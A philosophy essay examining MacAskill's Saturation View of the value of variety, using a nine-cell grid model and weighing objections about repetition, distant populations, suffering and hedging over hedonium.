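On Unification combined with the total view, a perfect copy adds nothing, but a copy that sees one petal in a different shade adds its full value. On the Saturation View, both copies add almost the same amount, so changing the petals a billion times does little to solve the problem of repetition. Yudkowsky likewise holds that recolouring the pixels doesn't solve it.

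Additional copies may not matter noticeably less until an astronomical number exist. Suppose it takes 10³⁶ copies of one blissful mind to reach half the limit for its type, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is the number of copies divided by 10³⁶. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If all of them were copies of that blissful mind, they would reach 99% of the limit for its type. Dividing them equally among 100 very different types would reach half the limit for each, or about 50 times as much value in total.

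The case for variety requires only diminishing returns, not a limit. If φ were a logarithm, each further copy would add less value than the one before, but enough copies could still create any amount of value. MacAskill includes the limit because it prevents fanaticism.

### A world with nine cells

Forethought's draft illustrates the calculation with a small model in which the landscape is a three-by-three grid. Each outer cell is a type of clearly good or bad experience, and its light spreads equally over that cell and all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. A type in the middle of an edge lights six cells, and one in a corner lights four. The centre cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, which light only their own cell. The function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

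Suppose a builder has enough resources for 12 units of pleasure. If all 12 are of the type in the middle of the top edge, each of the six cells in the top two rows gets 2 units and has a value of 2/3, for a total of 4. If the builder splits the 12 units evenly between that type and the one opposite it, both types reach the middle row, and the total rises to 5.

| Pleasure produced | Intensity in each top cell | Each middle cell | Each bottom cell | Total value |
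|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units at the top edge | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 at the top edge, 6 at the bottom | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 at the top edge, 3 at the bottom | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

In the bottom row of the table, the second type yields only half as much pleasure from the same resources. The builder gets 9 units of pleasure instead of 12, but the world is still better than the monoculture. The builder would need 30 units to reach a value of 5 with only one type.

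No monoculture can reach a value of 6, however much pleasure it contains, while a fully varied world can approach 9. The grid is so small that two opposite types are enough to approach 9. MacAskill thinks a realistic landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience covering only a tiny part of it.

A world with only barely good experiences can't even reach a value of 1. This matters if mild pleasures, like those of Crisp's oyster, take the fewest resources to produce. On the total view, enough oysters would be better than any given number of Haydns. In the nine-cell model, no number of oysters would be better than a moderately large and varied population with intense pleasures.

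Lammens objects that the theory simply assumes barely pleasant experiences are less varied than wonderful ones, when they might be as varied or more so. MacAskill replies that a bike ride can be only slightly pleasant, but a flash of creative insight or a sense of the sublime can't, so intense experiences include types that mild ones don't. He also allows that the landscape can represent only the variety worth having, rather than similarity in any independent sense, and that we can judge on moral grounds that mild pleasures contain little of that variety. People who already dislike the Repugnant Conclusion may accept this reply, but it gives others no reason to accept it.

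### Varied bliss without lives

The Saturation View counts experiences by default, rather than whole lives, and MacAskill's reason for this is moral. If it counted lives, it could imply that we should help people with unusual lives before people with common ones, even if those with unusual lives were already better off and would gain less.

If value depends on how many different experiences there are, the best future still need not contain anyone with much of a life. One stripped-down mind could feel awe, another could feel cosy, and a third could taste nectar as a butterfly does. The builder would make a great many kinds of hedonium instead of one.

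Some types of experience might still require a life, such as seeing an old friend again, which feels different from meeting a stranger. But if false memories would produce the same feeling, the builder could create the reunion without the friendship, just as the man in the loop can hear his girlfriend say yes without having spent three years with her.

Specialised minds could also produce varied pleasures more efficiently than one long life. Suppose every mind uses 10 units of resources a second for basic machinery, plus one unit for each kind of pleasure it can feel, whether or not it is feeling it. A mind equipped for 100 kinds uses 110 units a second, even though it feels only one at a time. A mind equipped for only one kind uses 11, so a set of these specialists would produce the same range of pleasures ten times as efficiently. A single mind would use fewer resources if it could load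 the machinery for each pleasure only when needed, but it still wouldn't need to remember the previous pleasure.

If the theory counted lives instead, the builder would have to vary the lives, but some could still be very short. A theory of well-being that includes knowledge and friendship would give the builder more reason to produce lives, because the landscape would then include types of understanding and companionship. That reason comes from the theory of well-being, not from the value of variety.

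### Who gains from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that changing Homogeneity into Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Those people could reasonably complain, since they don't enjoy the extra variety and may not even know about it. Thornley also cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at. A galaxy of identical blissful butterflies would soon bore a visitor, but the repetition wouldn't make any butterfly's life less pleasant.

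MacAskill answers that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, not in a benefit to each person. Anyone who rules out such values must also deny that art, knowledge or nature can make the world better without making someone better off. Hedonists do deny this, so the reply won't persuade them.

He also compares the complaint with one that could be made on behalf of a single moment of your life. If you choose a varied life, your experience next Tuesday is slightly less wonderful than the best one available, but the choice isn't a mistake, because your life as a whole is richer. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, so perhaps they should think of the universe in the same way.

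The comparison is weaker than it looks, because next Tuesday's sacrifice makes your life better and you are still there to live it, but nobody lives the life of the universe. MacAskill calls the thought that we are all living one life a poetic way of putting it, but without something like that thought, Thornley's question remains unanswered.

Thornley's complaint is weaker against someone who is deciding which minds to create. If a builder makes an awestruck mind with 9 units of pleasure instead of another butterfly with 10, the awestruck mind hasn't lost a unit, because it would not otherwise have existed. The complaint applies fully if a mind already exists and the builder refuses to improve its life because the improvement would make it too much like everyone else.

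A reader of MacAskill's replies suggests that variety might matter for its effect on individuals. On an objective-list theory, friendship might be worth less between exact copies, so people in Homogeneity could be worse off than people in Variety. It is also unclear how the copies got their identical lives. If each copy remembers friends who were all different, either those friends exist somewhere or the memories are false. The most efficient unit might then be a whole community, and the reader doesn't find it obviously bad to copy an improved Earth repeatedly.

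This suggests that people dislike a monoculture partly because each copy contains so little. Repeating an Earth full of different people seems much less bleak than repeating one second of pleasure. But this explanation gives someone who values only pleasure no reason to object to identical copies. A butterfly that feels bliss alone has no friendships that duplication could spoil, and it loses nothing if the next butterfly is identical.

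### What happens elsewhere

On the Saturation View, a pleasure here can be worth less because of similar pleasures far away. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's forum post, finds this very hard to accept. A deep and happy life would add almost no value if enough similar lives already existed in distant galaxies, and we would usually have no way of knowing whether they did.

MacAskill thinks other populations would rarely affect the value of what we create. On this view, if two populations have sufficiently different experiences, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. Each experience affects only the value of others very similar to it, so ancient Egyptians or aliens would make no difference unless there were a vast number of them with experiences very similar to those we might create. If someone had already made trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian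 society, MacAskill thinks it would be natural to prefer making something new.

Häberli replies that many objections in population ethics involve enormous numbers, including the Repugnant Conclusion, which MacAskill uses against the total view. MacAskill therefore can't dismiss a problem for his own view just because it needs enormous numbers too. That seems fair, especially for hedonium, since filling galaxies with it would involve such numbers.

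An infinite universe makes the problem worse. If it is varied enough, every possible kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, and the whole landscape is as bright as it can be, so nothing anyone does could make the world better. Forethought's draft acknowledges that this may well be our universe. MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Each new pleasure would then improve the world by an infinitely small amount. The total view also has trouble with an infinite universe.

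But if this solution works, it seems to make a monoculture the best choice again. Suppose every cell in the nine-cell model already has an intensity of 99. Adding 12 units of pleasure to one edge type now raises the total value by 0.001176, and splitting them between two opposite types raises it by 0.001182. Splitting the pleasure is therefore only 0.5% better, compared with 25% better in an empty world. The higher the background intensity, the less it matters whether the builder adds one kind of pleasure or several. Against an infinite background, no finite addition changes the intensity enough for diminishing returns to set in, so the builder should pick the type with the best return on resources and copy it for as long as the resources last.

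### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns pain. If copies of a pain also count for less and less, adding more of one kind of agony hardly matters once there is enough of it. Suppose six cells in the model each have an intensity of 99 from a single kind of torture. Adding more victims, however many, can lower the value of the world by at most another 0.06. If the world contains no pleasure, adding 0.12 units of it to one edge type raises the value by about 0.118. Creating that small pleasure together with a trillion more victims would therefore count as an improvement.

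If repetition also makes suffering matter less, a second galaxy of identical dolorium might barely count. But from a victim's point of view, the torture is just as bad whether or not others have suffered the same way.

One response is to let suffering add up without limit while keeping goodness limited. MacAskill resists this because it brings back fanaticism, where a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. He prefers to set the limit on badness so high that additional suffering counts for little only in very strange situations, which makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it.

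It is also unclear whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill imagines a Diverse Hell, where each person suffers a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the person who suffers most in Diverse Hell. He is weakly inclined to think Diverse Hell is worse, even though almost everyone in it suffers less. A forum commenter who considers a similar choice between tortures prefers whichever option has less suffering.

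MacAskill offers a variant that treats all suffering as a single type, so its variety makes no difference. But if the total badness of that type is still limited, then once there is a large amount of any suffering, more suffering of any kind would add little badness.

### Is variety only useful?

Variety often benefits people because they learn from those who live differently, and because societies that try many things are more likely to find good ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that MacAskill has therefore misunderstood why variety matters. It cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's claim that people need a variety of situations to develop their powers, and John Stuart Mill's defence of "experiments in living", through which a society learns what sorts of lives are good. It argues that no theorist can map valuable experiences in advance, because knowledge of what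 is worth wanting is scattered among many people, who work it out by living and arguing. It adds that a theorist who sets the map's distances and limits can make it give whatever answers already seemed right.

This is a strong objection to anyone confident that they have found the best possible design, but it's less clear that it answers MacAskill's question about Variety and Homogeneity. The essay agrees that some futures are much better than others, so people can compare at least some of them. A hedonist will also deny that pleasure becomes good only after people have worked out that it is. A baby's pleasure, for example, seems good before the baby has worked out anything.

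If variety matters only because it helps people discover or develop things, it should have no value in a universe of isolated blissful minds. These minds never meet, learn or invent, so none of them gains from being different from the others. MacAskill still thinks repetition would be a loss in such a universe.

A feeling can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Yudkowsky thinks we evolved a desire for novelty because it made us explore, so we would expect the desire to persist even when exploring no longer helps us. He compares it with sex, which people still enjoy when they use birth control. This explains why we want novelty for its own sake, but it doesn't show that minds without the desire are missing something.

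The two Hells give some further evidence that we like variety because it is useful. A wider range of tortures helps nobody explore or learn anything useful, so we would expect variety to seem much less important there, and it does, even to MacAskill. This evidence isn't decisive, because variety might improve good things without making bad things worse.

People may instead prefer Variety because they don't quite believe that the best life in Homogeneity is really the best. If we copy one design everywhere and it turns out to be worthless, we lose everything, so variety protects us against being wrong about what is valuable. MacAskill agrees that hedging is sometimes sensible but thinks Homogeneity would still be worse if we were certain which life was best.

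The two ideas need different kinds of variety. Suppose a builder runs a million different pleasures, such as awe, triumph and cosiness, on identical chips. This is real variety on the Saturation View, but it offers no protection if chips of that kind can't feel anything. A hedge against that possibility might need only two designs that produce the same pleasure, one made of silicon and one of living tissue. Anyone who still prefers the million pleasures when all the chips are known to be conscious can't be worried about the chips, but they might still be hedging against a mistake about which pleasures are best, which is harder to rule out.

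### Hedging when unsure about hedonium

Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to diversify. Suppose a galaxy of happy people is worth 1 unit, and a galaxy of hedonium is worth 1,000 units if pleasure is all that matters and nothing otherwise. If a builder thinks there is a 1% chance that pleasure is all that matters, a galaxy of hedonium has an expected value of 10 units. A builder who maximises expected value should therefore fill every galaxy with hedonium, despite thinking there is a 99% chance that all of it is worthless.

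This calculation works only if the two theories measure value in the same units. A thousand units of value under hedonism may not be comparable with units under a theory on which friendship has value. One alternative is to count the best possible future as equally good on each theory. The builder would still hedge little, because everything would go toward the best future according to whichever theory seemed more likely.

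To get a mixed future, the builder has to care more about the first galaxy given to each theory than about the last. Suppose the value of a future on each theory is the square root of the share of resources that goes to what it favours. If x is the share for hedonium and the builder is 60% confident in hedonism, the aim is to maximise

0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x).

The best share for hedonium is about 69%, but it falls to about 1% if the builder is only 10% confident in hedonism. A different curve would give different shares, and the theories don't determine which curve to use.

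On this approach, the builder would want designs that could fail for different reasons. Some of the hedonium might have memory, and some might be biological. The rest of the resources could go to happy people with friends, whose lives are good on nearly every theory. A few dozen designs might be enough, whereas the Saturation View would require trillions of trillions of kinds of experience.

The builder could also wait, because Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed in colonising space applies to the choice of what to build. If further research would raise the chance of getting the full value of the universe by one percentage point, it would be worth doing even if it delayed converting any galaxies by millions of years.
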